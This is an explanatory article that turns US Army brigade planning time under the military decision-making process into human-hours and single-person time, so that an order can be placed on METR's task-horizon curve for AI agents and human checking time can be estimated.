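# Converting military staff planning into step counts and task-horizon equivalents

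## Staff planning and task horizons: the terms needed

A military staff is the group of officers and soldiers who help a commander plan and run operations. Much of their work is turning a mission from the headquarters above into an order for the units below. US Army staffs do this with the seven-step military decision-making process (MDMP). An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. Researchers rate such agents by their task horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes with a stated probability, measured in the hours a skilled person would need.

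Knowing that a model completes 16-hour software tasks half the time is not enough to estimate its chance of producing an order for a brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers. The figure marks one point on a curve for software tasks, and a brigade order can't be placed on that curve until someone estimates how long one competent person would need to produce it. Staffs instead count the clock hours between receiving the mission and issuing the order, with many people working at once. Two analysts who agree entirely about the model can still reach very different estimates if they convert those clock hours into one person's working time differently.

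### What a staff is, and which manual it follows

The commander makes the decisions, and the staff gathers the information, works out the options and writes the result down. The staff is divided into sections by function, including intelligence, maneuver, fires (artillery and other long-range weapons) and sustainment (supply, maintenance, medical care). According to a handbook on the military decision-making process (MDMP) from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects experience from Army exercises and operations, each staff member tracks information in his or her own field, assesses what it means for the options under study, and uses it to make a recommendation.

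The number of people involved depends on whom one counts. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), an Army paper on planning in large-scale combat, gives figures for a division, the level above a brigade. Its plans cell has nine authorized posts, and its future operations cell, which prepares the next fight, has five. Both cells are supposed to draw on specialists from the rest of the staff, and some divisions have more than 580 authorized personnel. When an analyst multiplies clock hours by headcount, the choice between counting the plans cell and counting everyone can therefore change the result by a factor of more than sixty.

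Field Manual (FM) 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*, governs the procedure. The current edition dates from November 2024 and is the newest in Harrell's reference list. Copies of its predecessors remain online and are easy to cite by accident. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations* (1997) already had the seven steps in their present order. The Army rescinded an earlier FM 5-0, *The Operations Process*, in 2012 and revived the number in 2022 for a manual devoted to planning, as the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* announced. That edition, the U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), replaced several chapters of FM 6-0 (2014). Kuczynski's *Military Decision-Making Process* (2023) names the 2022 edition as the doctrine to follow, which was correct at the time.

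The editions differ little for most purposes, since the steps have kept their order and nearly all of their names. The difference matters when someone counts the activities inside each step, because the Army has revised the procedure since the 1997 and 2014 texts.

### The seven steps

The Army defines the military decision-making process (MDMP) as an iterative method for understanding the situation and mission, developing a course of action and producing a plan or order. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)* reproduces this definition. "Iterative" means that the staff repeats a step when the facts change. The step names below come from the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), a working companion to the doctrine.

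1. Receipt of mission. A mission arrives from the headquarters above, or the commander sees one coming. The staff collects its maps and data, works out how much time it has, and sends the units below a first notice.
2. Mission analysis. The staff works out its tasks, limits, facts, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a solution. The step yields a statement of the mission and the commander's guidance for the rest of the planning.
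3. Course of action (COA) development. A course of action is one candidate way of accomplishing the mission. The staff compares the strength of the two sides, generates options, arrays forces on the map, assigns headquarters to command them, and turns each option into a sketch and a written statement.
4. COA analysis. The staff war-games each option, playing it through move by move against the enemy's likely responses. It records the outcome in a synchronization matrix, a table of what each unit and function does at each stage.
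5. COA comparison. The staff weighs the options against each other on criteria such as speed or risk, usually in a decision matrix with one column for each option.
6. COA approval. The staff recommends an option, and the commander accepts it, changes it or sends the staff back to work.
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition. The staff writes the order, sends it out and hands the plan over to the people who will run the operation. The 1997 manual called this step simply "orders production".

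Doctrine breaks each step down further into numbered substeps, which are what an analyst counts.

The steps depend on one another. Harrell objects to divisions that try to develop and analyze courses of action in a single meeting, because a war game needs a finished course of action to work on. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, a staff's early mistakes do more and more harm as planning goes on. A staff that overlooks a river crossing in mission analysis will develop, war-game and compare three options that all lack bridging equipment. An agent's early mistakes carry forward in the same way, which is the main reason not to treat an order as a set of separate short writing jobs.

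Harrell reports that staffs skip COA analysis in most of the Army's large division exercises and publish a concept without the detail that units need to act together. So "as good as a staff" is an ambiguous standard. An agent that carried out all seven steps of the procedure passably might produce a more detailed order than many of the divisions in those exercises and still fall well short of what the manual requires.

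Headquarters that command more than one service use the joint planning process (JPP), which has the same overall structure. The U.S. Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook* lists its seven steps: initiating planning, analyzing the mission, developing courses of action, war-gaming them, comparing them, approving one, and writing the plan or order.

### Orders and their parts

A warning order gives advance notice so that lower units can start preparing before the plan is complete. An operation order is the full order. A fragmentary order changes an order already issued and covers only the parts that change.

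In a textbook run of the MDMP, the staff sends three warning orders and then the operation order. The mix of orders changes in combat. The appendix *Combat Orders*, from an older Army manual, calls warning and fragmentary orders the normal means of communicating in combat, and Harrell describes current practice in much the same way. A division writes one large operation order before the fighting and then works from fragmentary orders, often daily. Because time is short once the fighting starts, Harrell recommends that staffs normally give the first warning order for each new phase by word of mouth and combine the second and third into one. An estimate of what it takes "to write an order" therefore has to specify the kind of order, because a fragmentary order that moves one boundary is far smaller than the first operation order for a whole campaign.

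The operation order has five paragraphs, and every Army order follows the same sequence so that a reader under pressure knows where to look:

- Situation: the enemy, friendly units nearby, terrain, weather and civilians.
- Mission: who does what, when, where and why, in a sentence or so.
- Execution: the commander's intent, the concept of the operation and the tasks of each subordinate unit. This is normally the longest paragraph.
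- Sustainment: supply, transport, maintenance, medical support.
- Command and signal: where the commander will be, who takes over if the commander is lost, and how units communicate.

The five paragraphs are followed by lettered annexes, each written by a particular staff section. Annex A shows which units serve under which headquarters. Annex M, which Harrell wants staffs to organize by phase, sets out how the headquarters will judge whether the operation is succeeding. The annexes usually hold most of the pages and most of the opportunities for contradiction, for instance when the fires annex puts the guns where the sustainment annex provides no way to deliver ammunition. The other services use much the same layout. The U.S. Air Force's *Five Paragraph Order Training Tool Guide*, for example, has slightly different headings and describes the order as the final product of a planning process.

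The Civil Air Patrol, the Air Force's civilian auxiliary, teaches that a plan rests on assumptions, while an order rests on facts and carries a definite date and time. This distinction is a little too neat for a real battlefield, but it identifies work that is easy to leave out of an estimate. Before a plan becomes an order, someone has to check whether each assumption is true.

### What a task horizon is

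METR, a research organization that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 and keeps its results on a separate page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that is less affected by one very slow attempt. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. The 80% horizon, which is always shorter, is the length at which it passes through 80%.

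There are over a hundred tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can usually check the result. The people whose times set the scale have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior knowledge of the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks its figures probably overstate how long someone who already knew the project would take. A brigade planner who has served with the same commander for a year, and has driven over the ground, knows a great deal that isn't written down. If he could write the order in 16 hours, a capable outsider with only the files might need several times that, and the outsider's time is the one that belongs on METR's scale.

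A task horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes people, not how long an agent can run without help. On the tasks that agents do complete, METR finds them typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't indicate how long an agent would take to produce an order. It shouldn't be compared with the staff's deadline either, so a staff with 12 hours to plan does not need a model with a 12-hour horizon.

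Treating the horizon as a limit below which a model can be trusted is a more serious mistake. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails, by definition, half the time on 16-hour tasks. Its chance of success rises gradually as tasks get shorter, but there is no length at which failures stop. A 99% horizon would be closer to what a commander wants, but METR does not publish one because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

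The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be very different. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A brigade order could be among the tasks a model always fails, in which case running the model ten times would produce ten bad orders. Until somebody tests a model on orders, the curve gives only a reasonable starting guess.

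### The conversion in four operations

The conversion starts with the planning time, which is the elapsed hours from receiving the mission to issuing the order. Army staffs follow a one-third/two-thirds rule, under which a headquarters uses at most a third of the available time for its own planning and leaves the rest to its subordinates.

The next step is to convert those clock hours into hours of work, using one of two quantities that are easy to confuse. Human-hours are the total hours the staff works on the plan, so nine planners working ten hours each make 90 human-hours. Single-person time is how long one competent person would need to do the whole job alone, and only this figure fits METR's scale. In this example, it may be lower than 90 hours, because a lone planner has no colleagues to brief or meetings to attend, or higher, because few people know artillery, supply and intelligence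 equally well.

METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem. In staff planning, the sections can draft many of their annexes in parallel, but the war game has to wait for the course of action. Putting all the human-hours on the curve as one unbroken task would therefore make the job look harder for an agent than it is.

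The third operation is to count the steps. Depending on the purpose, these can be doctrine's substeps, the separate judgments that a staff product must contain, or the single actions an agent takes. The count is a check on the hours because it shows how small errors add up. If an order depended on 100 judgments, and an agent got each one right 99% of the time with nobody catching its errors, all 100 would be right in about 37% of attempts. Staffs do catch errors, so the real figure depends heavily on review.

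The last step is to find the single-person time on the model's curve and read off the success rate. If the brigade order would take one person 16 hours, the model in the opening question has a 50% chance of completing a software task of that length, the closest available stand-in for the order. If the order would take longer, the chance falls below 50% and the estimate is less certain, because METR has warned since May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

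## How much time the one-third/two-thirds rule gives a staff to plan

Analysts seldom have a record of how long a particular staff planned, so they usually estimate the starting clock hours with the one-third/two-thirds rule. Under the U.S. Army's 2020 staff reference guide, subordinate units get at least two-thirds of the available time to plan and prepare. Available time runs from receiving the mission to starting the operation.

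A brigade that receives a mission at 1000 on Monday and must attack at 1000 on Wednesday has 48 hours. Under the one-third/two-thirds rule, it has 16 hours to plan, so its order is due at 0200 on Tuesday. Its battalions then have 32 hours. The rest of the conversion uses this brigade and its 16 hours.

The 16 hours are a maximum, and a brigade that issues a good order after ten hours follows the rule better than one that uses all sixteen. The brigade's share also depends on when the available time ends. In *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, Perez (2025) counts a company's three available hours to the moment it starts moving, which may be well before it meets the enemy. If the brigade's lead battalion has to leave its assembly area six hours before the attack, the available time is 42 hours and the brigade's third falls to 14. An estimate that mentions only "48 hours' notice"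 doesn't show whether the brigade has 16 hours to plan or 14.

### How the rule compounds down the chain of command

The battalions apply the same rule to their 32 hours, and the companies apply it to what the battalions leave. If T is the time the top headquarters starts with, then T × (2/3)^k is left after k levels have each taken their third. The strict arithmetic for the brigade looks like this:

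| Headquarters | Time left when its order from above arrives | Its own planning time | Its order is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade | 48 h | 16 h | hour 16 |
| Battalion | 32 h | 10.7 h | hour 26.7 |
| Company | 21.3 h | 7.1 h | hour 33.8 |
| Platoon | 14.2 h | 4.7 h | hour 38.5 |

By the time the platoon leader has finished, four headquarters have used about 80% of the 48 hours, and the soldiers have 9.5 hours to do whatever had to wait for the final order. If the brigade takes 24 hours instead of 16, everyone below it has less time. The battalion's planning time drops to 8 hours and the company's to 5.3.

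The rule can also be used to work out how much time the higher headquarters had. If a brigade has 48 hours, its division had 72 and used 24 of them. Accounts of a division working on 72 hours' notice and a brigade working on 48 can therefore describe the same operation.

The two-thirds has to cover both planning and preparation, and in a defense preparation can take most of it because troops have to dig positions, lay mines and string wire. In *Saber Junction 25*, Neal (2026) describes a training-center battle in which he commanded the 2nd Cavalry Regiment, a brigade-sized unit. After the regiment had spent 36 hours preparing to defend, its obstacle belt was still incomplete, and the enemy broke through at a seam between two units. Neal blames late planning and the surge of work that followed to make up for it.

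With 48 hours' notice, the rule would have given subordinates only 32 hours, too few for those 36 hours of preparation. One remedy is to subtract the preparation first and divide what is left, which leaves 12 hours for planning at all levels, including 4 for the brigade. Neal's 36 hours presumably include some planning, and engineers can start digging before the order is final, so 4 hours is too pessimistic. But the same notice can give a brigade anything between 4 and 16 hours, depending on whether the analyst subtracts preparation before or after dividing by three, so judging an estimate for a defense requires knowing which was done.

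### How the 16 hours divide among the seven steps

The guide includes a generic timetable that splits planning time by fixed percentages. For the brigade that received its mission at 1000 on Monday, it works out as follows:

| Steps | Share | Time | Finished by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | 30% | 4 h 48 min | 1448 Monday |
| Course of action development | 20% | 3 h 12 min | 1800 Monday |
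| Course of action analysis, comparison and approval | 30% | 4 h 48 min | 2248 Monday |
| Orders production | 20% | 3 h 12 min | 0200 Tuesday |

Receipt of mission has no share of its own here. A second table in the guide gives ranges of 30–35% and 15–20%, but it also puts half the time before the war game and half from the war game on. In *Planning*, Pitts (2025), a retired colonel who observed units at the Army's training center in Hohenfels, Germany, cites the same 30% and 20% from FM 5-0 for the opening steps. He doubts that many staffs keep to them because, in his experience, they jump straight to courses of action.

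The timetable has no slack, and the guide suggests ways to add some. One is to take 25% off the top before dividing the time, as a reserve for surprises. The wording leaves it unclear whether the 25% comes out of all 48 hours or only the brigade's 16. The brigade gets 12 hours to plan either way, but the reserve is 12 hours in the first reading and 4 in the second, which leaves the battalions 24 or 32 hours.

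Another suggestion is that headquarters without full-time planners leave three to four hours between steps so that people can do their other work. This hardly fits in the 48-hour case. Three gaps between the four blocks of the timetable would take 9 to 12 of the 16 hours, leaving 4 to 7 for planning. Six gaps between all seven steps would take at least 18 hours, more than the brigade has. A staff that is also fighting a battle may therefore spend much less than the full 16 hours planning.

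The rule can also put the order briefing at an awkward hour. In the guide's example, the briefing falls at 0200, but the commander wants to give it in person and the battalion commanders need a few hours to travel each way. The brigade would have to move the briefing to the previous evening and lose planning time, or hold it after dawn and take time from the battalions.

### Warning orders and parallel planning

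The compounded figures assume that each headquarters waits for the full order from above before it starts planning. Army staffs try to avoid this through parallel planning, in which two or more levels plan the same operation at nearly the same time. The higher headquarters enables this by sending warning orders. The guide distinguishes parallel planning from collaborative planning, in which the levels share ideas and plan together in real time.

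The brigade sends one warning order soon after the mission arrives, a second after mission analysis, and a third once the commander has approved a course of action. On the timetable above, the battalions learn the brigade's mission at about 1448 on Monday and its chosen concept at about 2248. The full order follows at 0200 on Tuesday, and a battalion's own order is due at 1240 that day. The battalion has 10.7 hours to plan if it starts from the full order, almost 14 if it starts from the approved concept, and almost 22 if it starts from the end of the brigade's mission analysis.

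The extra hours are more useful if the early notice stays accurate. From 1448 a battalion staff can study the ground and the enemy and check its fuel and ammunition. It can't settle its scheme of maneuver until the brigade has one, and if the brigade commander rejects the brigade staff's preferred option at 2200, some of the battalion's work is wasted. Battalion planning time is best estimated as a range of about 11 to 22 hours, with a note on which warning order the count starts from.

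The brigade gets the same benefit from its division. Harrell wants a division's warning order for each phase to go out early enough for its targeting staff to request support 72 to 96 hours before execution. A brigade under such a division would hear of the operation at least a day before its 48 hours began. The 16 hours would then understate how long the brigade's planners had been thinking about the problem, but would still be the time between the brigade receiving the division's order and issuing its own.

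Perez's company shows parallel planning at its fastest. The company has three hours before it must move, so under the rule its commander has one hour to plan. He spends five minutes receiving the mission and sending a warning order, 25 minutes on a tentative plan, 20 on completing it and 10 on issuing the order. The warning order names a formation that the company has already rehearsed, so vehicle crews start practicing at once. Meanwhile, the platoon leaders work out what the enemy might do, and the second-in-command collects the supply reports. The platoons therefore get nearly three hours of useful time, instead of the two they would get under a strict application of the rule.

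The company can plan in one hour only because it had written procedures, drilled formations and a study of the terrain before the mission arrived. Even so, Perez accepts that the hour is too short for detailed planning, and he has the commander add only essential map markings. He also observes that Army schools train junior leaders on planning periods of four to eight hours, when the real ones may last one or two. The 7.1 hours that strict arithmetic gives a company in the 48-hour case fall within the schools' range.

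### What training centers and Warfighter exercises show

Observers at Army exercises report that staffs often break the rule, but they seldom say by how many hours. The staffs Pitts watched had usually just formed and were running the full procedure for the first or second time. They worked inefficiently, tried to abbreviate the process, and "consistently denied subordinate echelons their two-thirds". Pitts gives no figure for the overrun, but if his experience is typical, a real brigade with 48 hours will often take more than 16 of them, leaving its battalions less time than the table above allows.

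Harrell thinks a properly manned division plans cell should be able to work through every step in about two days, though it will sometimes have more time and sometimes less. Under the one-third/two-thirds rule, a division planning at that pace would need six days' (144 hours') notice, which is feasible if the cell works on the fight after next, as Harrell wants. He also calls it unrealistic to complete the whole process every day, especially with several courses of action. That is hard to reconcile with the guide's generic timetable, which has staffs complete the whole process in 8 hours when they have 24 hours' notice, and in two and a half hours when they have 8. The guide does tell staffs to adjust these timelines to the situation. Still, the short columns are best read as a way of dividing up scarce time, and are weak evidence that a staff can do the full procedure that fast.

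Accounts of divisions also give a planning horizon, which is how far ahead the division looks and is easily mistaken for the time its staff spends on a plan. Kay, Cosmos and colleagues (2023) report in *Lessons from Large Scale Combat Operations Part I* that the 3rd Infantry Division kept a 96-hour horizon during a Warfighter exercise in November 2022, a goal they say divisions rarely reach. An analyst who enters 96 hours as planning time inflates the estimate about threefold, because the rule would allow the division at most 32. The same planners discuss when to shorten the horizon to 72 or 48 hours. Shortening it reduces the risk of wasting effort on a fight that never happens but increases the risk of losing the initiative to the enemy. At 72 hours, the division would take 24 and leave its brigades the 48 hours of the running case. At 48, a brigade would get only 32 hours in all, including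 10.7 to plan.

The hours a staff spends planning also differ from the hours it nominally has. *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 1*, a Center for Army Lessons Learned paper republished by Small Wars Journal, describes an exercise in which a headquarters packed its meetings into the day and left the night largely open. The meetings took up its planners' analysis time, so they worked past the end of their shifts to catch up. In Neal's regiment, the operations officer was supposed to run the planning but got drawn into the current fight and never fully did. Pitts adds that the war game usually happens in the dead of night, with tired participants who soon answer "no change" to every question. The timetable for the 48-hour case puts the war game between 1800 and 2248, and any delay pushes it later.

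Some staff sections get less planning time than others. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025), which covers four Warfighter exercises, reports that staffs concentrate on maneuver and fires and expect the supply and protection planners to adapt to the finished plan. If the brigade in the running case did this, and its supply officers started work when the commander approved a course of action at 2248, they would have only the last 3 hours 12 minutes of the brigade's 16 hours of planning.

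### Why the deadline does not measure difficulty

The 16 hours set the deadline for the order but are a much poorer measure of how hard it is to write. The guide applies the same percentages to the same steps whether the unit has 8 hours' notice or 96, so total planning time ranges from two and a half hours to 32. An attack on a given hill does not become thirteen times harder to plan because the order for it arrived three and a half days earlier. The paper in Small Wars Journal also gives a wide range for a division, where one full cycle of the process might take 96 hours, 24 hours or only two.

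Staffs adjust their planning to the time available. Pitts finds that when they have a lot of time, they keep adding detail, often unnecessarily, until the plan becomes rigid. According to the handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process*, planning time is often extremely limited both in real operations and at the training centers, and units then often omit steps. Harrell's finding that most divisions skip course of action analysis seems to be an example, since he puts some of the blame on how they schedule their meetings.

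More time doesn't reliably produce a better plan either. Pitts watched an airborne battalion that had written its order for seizing an airfield weeks before the exercise. Apart from a careful plan for the parachute drop, the order consisted of a route to the airfield and a circle around it, and the commander lost control of the fight. In the review afterwards, the commander and staff took 15 minutes to sketch a workable course of action that Pitts thought much better than the original. They had just fought the battle and had an observer prompting them, so 15 minutes isn't a fair estimate of the planning time, though weeks would be a far worse one.

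A staff with 32 hours usually produces a bigger order than a staff with two and a half, with more options war-gamed and more annexes, so planning time does increase with the size of the product, within limits. It is therefore sensible to specify which steps the staff carries out, how many courses of action it develops and which annexes it writes before estimating how long the work would take. If the question is only what this particular brigade would hand its battalions on 48 hours' notice, 16 hours is a fair first figure for the elapsed time, and Pitts's overruns are a reason to go higher. Converting that figure into an amount of work also requires the number of people planning and how much of the 16 hours each of them spent on the plan.

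In the running case, the brigade has a third of 48 hours, or 16 hours, to plan. This is also the longest horizon METR can measure reliably, but the match is a coincidence. If the brigade had received its mission a day earlier, it would have had 24 hours of planning time, and the attack would have been no harder to plan.

### The time left for human checking

The deadline directly affects one part of an estimate, the time people have to check the order. The brigade must issue the order by 0200 whether people or agents write it, so the sooner the draft is ready, the more time they have. Any figure for checking time depends on the assumption that agents are faster than people at staff work, as they are on METR's software tasks.

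Checking time is the planning time minus the time needed to brief the agent, run it and issue the order. Suppose the brigade's staff needs an hour to load the higher order, the maps and the commander's guidance, the agent takes three hours, and issuing the order takes another hour. That leaves 11 of the 16 hours for checking. In Perez's company, the warning order and the final briefing take 15 of the 60 minutes. An agent that ran for ten minutes would leave 35 for the commander to check its plan.

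Finding a serious error can use up much of the 11 hours. If the staff reads the draft for four hours and discovers that the agent missed a river, a second run takes three more hours, which leaves four hours to review the corrected order before the staff must send it out. If the staff found another serious error in that review, it would have no time for a third run.

Checking in stages is better. Pitts describes how gaps in a plan become harder to fix as time passes. They are easy to fix at the briefing on courses of action and awkward to fix at the rehearsal, and some are found only in the review after the battle. He recalls a night attack by four companies along a single route. The battalion had never set the order of march, and nobody noticed until a company commander asked about it at the end of the rehearsal. The timetable already has stopping points at 1448, 1800 and 2248. A commander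 who approves the mission analysis before the agent develops anything from it will catch the missing river while the omission is still easy to fix. But he has to be awake and available three times instead of once, and the agent has to wait for him.

The brigade could also give the saved time to its subordinate units. If it issued the order at hour 8, the battalions would have 40 hours instead of 32, and under the rule a battalion could plan for 13.3 hours and a company for 8.9. Many battalion commanders would probably prefer that, given Pitts's complaint about subordinates losing their two-thirds. But those eight hours would come out of the 11 available for checking, leaving the staff three hours to read the order.

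## From planning time to human-hours

The brigade in the running case has 16 hours of elapsed planning time, however many people write the order. Human-hours, the total worked by everyone, depend on the size of the staff and how much of the 16 hours they spend planning. Under the assumptions below, the total is 144 human-hours. Single-person time, for one planner working alone, is about 102 hours. Looking up 16 hours on a task-horizon curve would therefore understate the length of the job by a factor of about six, and looking up 144 would overstate it by about 40%.

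### Counting who works on the plan

To get human-hours, the analyst lists who takes part in each planning step and estimates what share of the step's time each person spends on the plan. The analyst then multiplies the length of each step by the sum of these shares and adds up the results to get the total for the order.

Suppose that 15 people work on the brigade's plan between 1000 on Monday and 0200 on Tuesday, and that each spends 60% of those 16 hours on it, or 9.6 hours. The remaining time is for eating, sleeping, guard duty and helping to run the current operation. The table applies these values to the timetable from the staff reference guide, then shows what happens if attendance varies from step to step.

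| Steps | Elapsed time | Human-hours, 15 people at 60% throughout | Human-hours, attendance varied (also assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | 4.8 h | 43.2 | 43.2 (15 people at 60%) |
| Course of action development | 3.2 h | 28.8 | 14.4 (5 people at 90%) |
| Course of action analysis, comparison and approval | 4.8 h | 43.2 | 36.0 (10 people at 75%) |
| Orders production | 3.2 h | 28.8 | 28.8 (15 people at 60%) |
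| Total | 16 h | 144 | 122.4 |

The varied column is probably closer to how staffs work, since a few planners usually draw up the courses of action while the rest do something else. But the flat rate is easier to check, and the difference between the two totals is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

The headcount should be based on who attends planning, which can differ greatly from who is assigned to it. *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)* (Scott, 2024) recommends that every unit's planning procedure state who takes part, and that list would be a good starting point for an estimate. Scott warns that this arrangement soon breaks down in the field, because the same officers also have to run current operations around the clock from scattered command posts. Units often end up with a single planner for a complex operation. That planner could work at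 most 16 hours before the brigade's deadline, and even with some help from the other sections the total would be far below 144 human-hours. Harrell describes a similar problem in divisions, where the officers the Army designates as planners tend to spend their time in their own sections.

*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes a test at Fort Leavenworth in which teams of only eight majors and lieutenant colonels each worked through a complete cycle of brigade decision-making. Eight people at 60% for 16 hours would make 77 human-hours. At 40% they would make 51, while 15 people at 80% would make 192. The order and the deadline are the same in all three cases, so a human-hour total is hard to judge without the headcount and percentage used to calculate it.

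### What one person would need

Part of the 144 hours exists only because many people share the work. If 3 of the 16 hours are briefings that all 15 attend, those briefings take 45 human-hours. A lone planner would brief only the commander, so the 45 hours shrink to 3. The other 99 hours don't change, so the single-person time is about 102 hours.

Every further hour of meetings with all 15 staff present would take another 14 hours off the single-person time, so the estimate depends on which meetings count as briefings. Counting a war game as a briefing would probably make the estimate too low. Participants mostly speak in turn, as they do in a briefing, but while one officer describes a move, others are working out ammunition and travel times, and a lone planner would have to do that work himself. If the brigade's war game lasted three hours with all 15 present, counting it as a briefing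 would reduce single-person time to 60 hours.

The 102 hours also include some duplicate reading. If each of the 15 people spends an hour reading the division's order, a lone planner would read it only once, saving 14 hours and needing about 88 in all.

The 99 hours assume that each piece of work goes to someone who knows the subject, so a lone planner would need longer. If half of those hours fall outside his field and take him twice as long, the total rises by about 50 hours to roughly 150. He could look up some of what he doesn't know in the U.S. Army's staff reference guide, which has appendices of planning factors for movement, intelligence, fires, sustainment and protection, with about 50 pages on sustainment alone. But he can't work out from a table of fuel consumption which supply route the enemy is likely to shell, and that sort of judgment is the main reason for having a specialist.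 The officers in the Fort Leavenworth test all came from the combat arms and still completed the cycle, but Kott and colleagues compare the two teams only with each other, so the test doesn't show how their plans would have compared with those of a full brigade staff.

A reasonable range for single-person time in this case is thus about 90 to 150 hours, with 102 as the working figure. These hours are for people who know the brigade, whereas METR's scale uses the times of newcomers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the scale, reports times for both groups on a few real problems in METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

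The fivefold ratio, which would turn 102 hours into 510, probably doesn't hold for a job this long. Kwa and colleagues reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. That time is fixed, so it would be a very small share of a 100-hour job. A newcomer to the brigade would still have a lot to learn about its commander, equipment and people, so 102 hours is more likely too low than too high for METR's scale.

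### Which figure belongs on the task-horizon scale

A main contributor to METR's time-horizon paper has described a horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that a model can replace half the time, meaning work done by one person, one thing after another. The people whose attempts set the scale also work this way, with the same instructions and tools as the agent, and none of the tasks involves cooperating with other people or agents. This is a strong reason to use single-person time. The 144 hours include 45 hours of people sitting through briefings together, and no task on METR's scale contains anything comparable.

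Putting 102 hours on the scale means treating the order as one continuous task, more than three times as long as the longest in the 2025 suite, which took people about 30 hours. It also assumes a single planner who knows every specialty well enough to do all the work alone. At ten hours a day, this planner would need about ten days, which is too long for any real brigade. The number can still be meaningful as a measure of the amount of work, but checking it would take a special study.

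The counter-argument is that nobody writes a brigade order that way, since the staff sections draft their annexes at the same time. METR counts work that people can easily split as many short tasks, and by that rule each officer's part should be a separate task. Excluding briefings, each of the 15 officers works 6.6 hours on the plan, which is well within the range METR can measure.

Treating the planning as 15 short tasks is justified only if the parts are independent. The staff's 45 human-hours in shared briefings are evidence against that, since most of the briefings would be unnecessary if the sections could work separately. If the artillery planner learns in a briefing that his guns have no road to move on, then the parts depend on each other, and fitting them together is a further task that the 15 short ones leave out. The brigade also needs every part to be right, so the whole order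 is less likely to be good than any one annex.

The most direct evidence on this comes from Kott and colleagues, who built a program to turn a sketched course of action into a detailed, war-gamed plan. They found that they couldn't usefully separate planning, scheduling, routing and the estimates of losses and supplies. A unit that arrives a few minutes after the enemy instead of a few minutes before may need to do something entirely different. A longer route chosen to avoid detection uses more fuel and changes the arrival time, which in turn changes the fight. Their program therefore alternates between these problems in small steps. The finding is strongest for course of action analysis, because they were dividing the calculations of one war game among algorithms, and the work of writing an order may be easier to divide among officers.

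Staffs sometimes split the work completely. Scott reports that officers commonly plan their own functions in isolation, out of step with each other and with current operations, and he regards this as a failure that a good procedure should prevent. Passing information between people is also unreliable. *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research* (Fallesen, 1993), a review for the Army's behavioral research institute, cites findings that staffs shared as little as 17% of the significant information. A lone planner, or an agent that has the whole problem in front of it, doesn't lose information this way.

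Single-person time is the better choice for the order as a whole. The argument for separate tasks is more convincing once the commander has approved a course of action, because by then the sections know what they are supporting. On the flat-rate figures, orders production accounts for about 29 of the 102 hours. An analyst could treat those as several short tasks and the remaining 73 hours as one long task, but would then need to add a task for checking the annexes against each other. Even so, 73 hours is far above the 16 that METR can reliably measure, so this compromise doesn't make the estimate much easier to use. The whole job falls within the reliable range only if mission analysis and the war game are separable too, and the evidence from Kott and colleagues goes against that.

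Human-hours are still the right figure for other questions. A brigade that wants to know how much staff work an agent would save should start from the 144 hours, including the briefings, because its officers do spend that time.

### What researchers have measured

No published study seems to have logged the hours of everyone on a staff through one full cycle of the military decision-making process, so the 15 people and the 60% can't be checked against a measured total, and neither can anyone else's inputs. The available evidence consists of staff sizes, some typical durations, and a few close observations of particular units.

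Harrell's division plans cell has nine posts and a two-day planning cycle. If all nine people worked 12 hours a day on nothing else, a cycle would take roughly 216 human-hours, not counting specialists borrowed from other sections. The two days are an experienced observer's judgment of what such a cell could manage. Harrell adds that the nine authorized posts include nobody for protection or command and control, so a complete team would be larger.

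Kott and colleagues report that war-gaming a division's course of action typically takes three or four people two to eight hours, or 6 to 32 human-hours. It isn't clear whether those hours cover one course of action or all of them, and commanders usually want at least three. If the range applies to each, three would take 18 to 96 human-hours. The running case's 43 human-hours for war-gaming, comparison and approval together are plausible on either reading, although its brigade is smaller than a division.

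They also show how much the figure depends on the tools. With their program, a user typically reached a satisfactory plan in 5 to 30 minutes. Nine serving or recently retired officers graded plans from the program and from human staffs without knowing how each had been made, using a ten-point scale where 5 meant typical Army quality. The program's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' 4.4, a difference well within the scatter of the grades. So human-hours from a staff with paper maps and a whiteboard may greatly overstate the work a staff with good software needs to do for the same product.

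For whole planning cycles, there are only scattered observations. Fallesen describes an observer who followed one battalion task force through three missions and found that a single person did most of the planning for each course of action. In a survey after the 1991 Gulf War, only 6% of responding commanders and staff officers said they had not shortened the procedure. Hours logged in units like these would therefore measure an abbreviated process, so an analyst couldn't use them as the time required for the full one.

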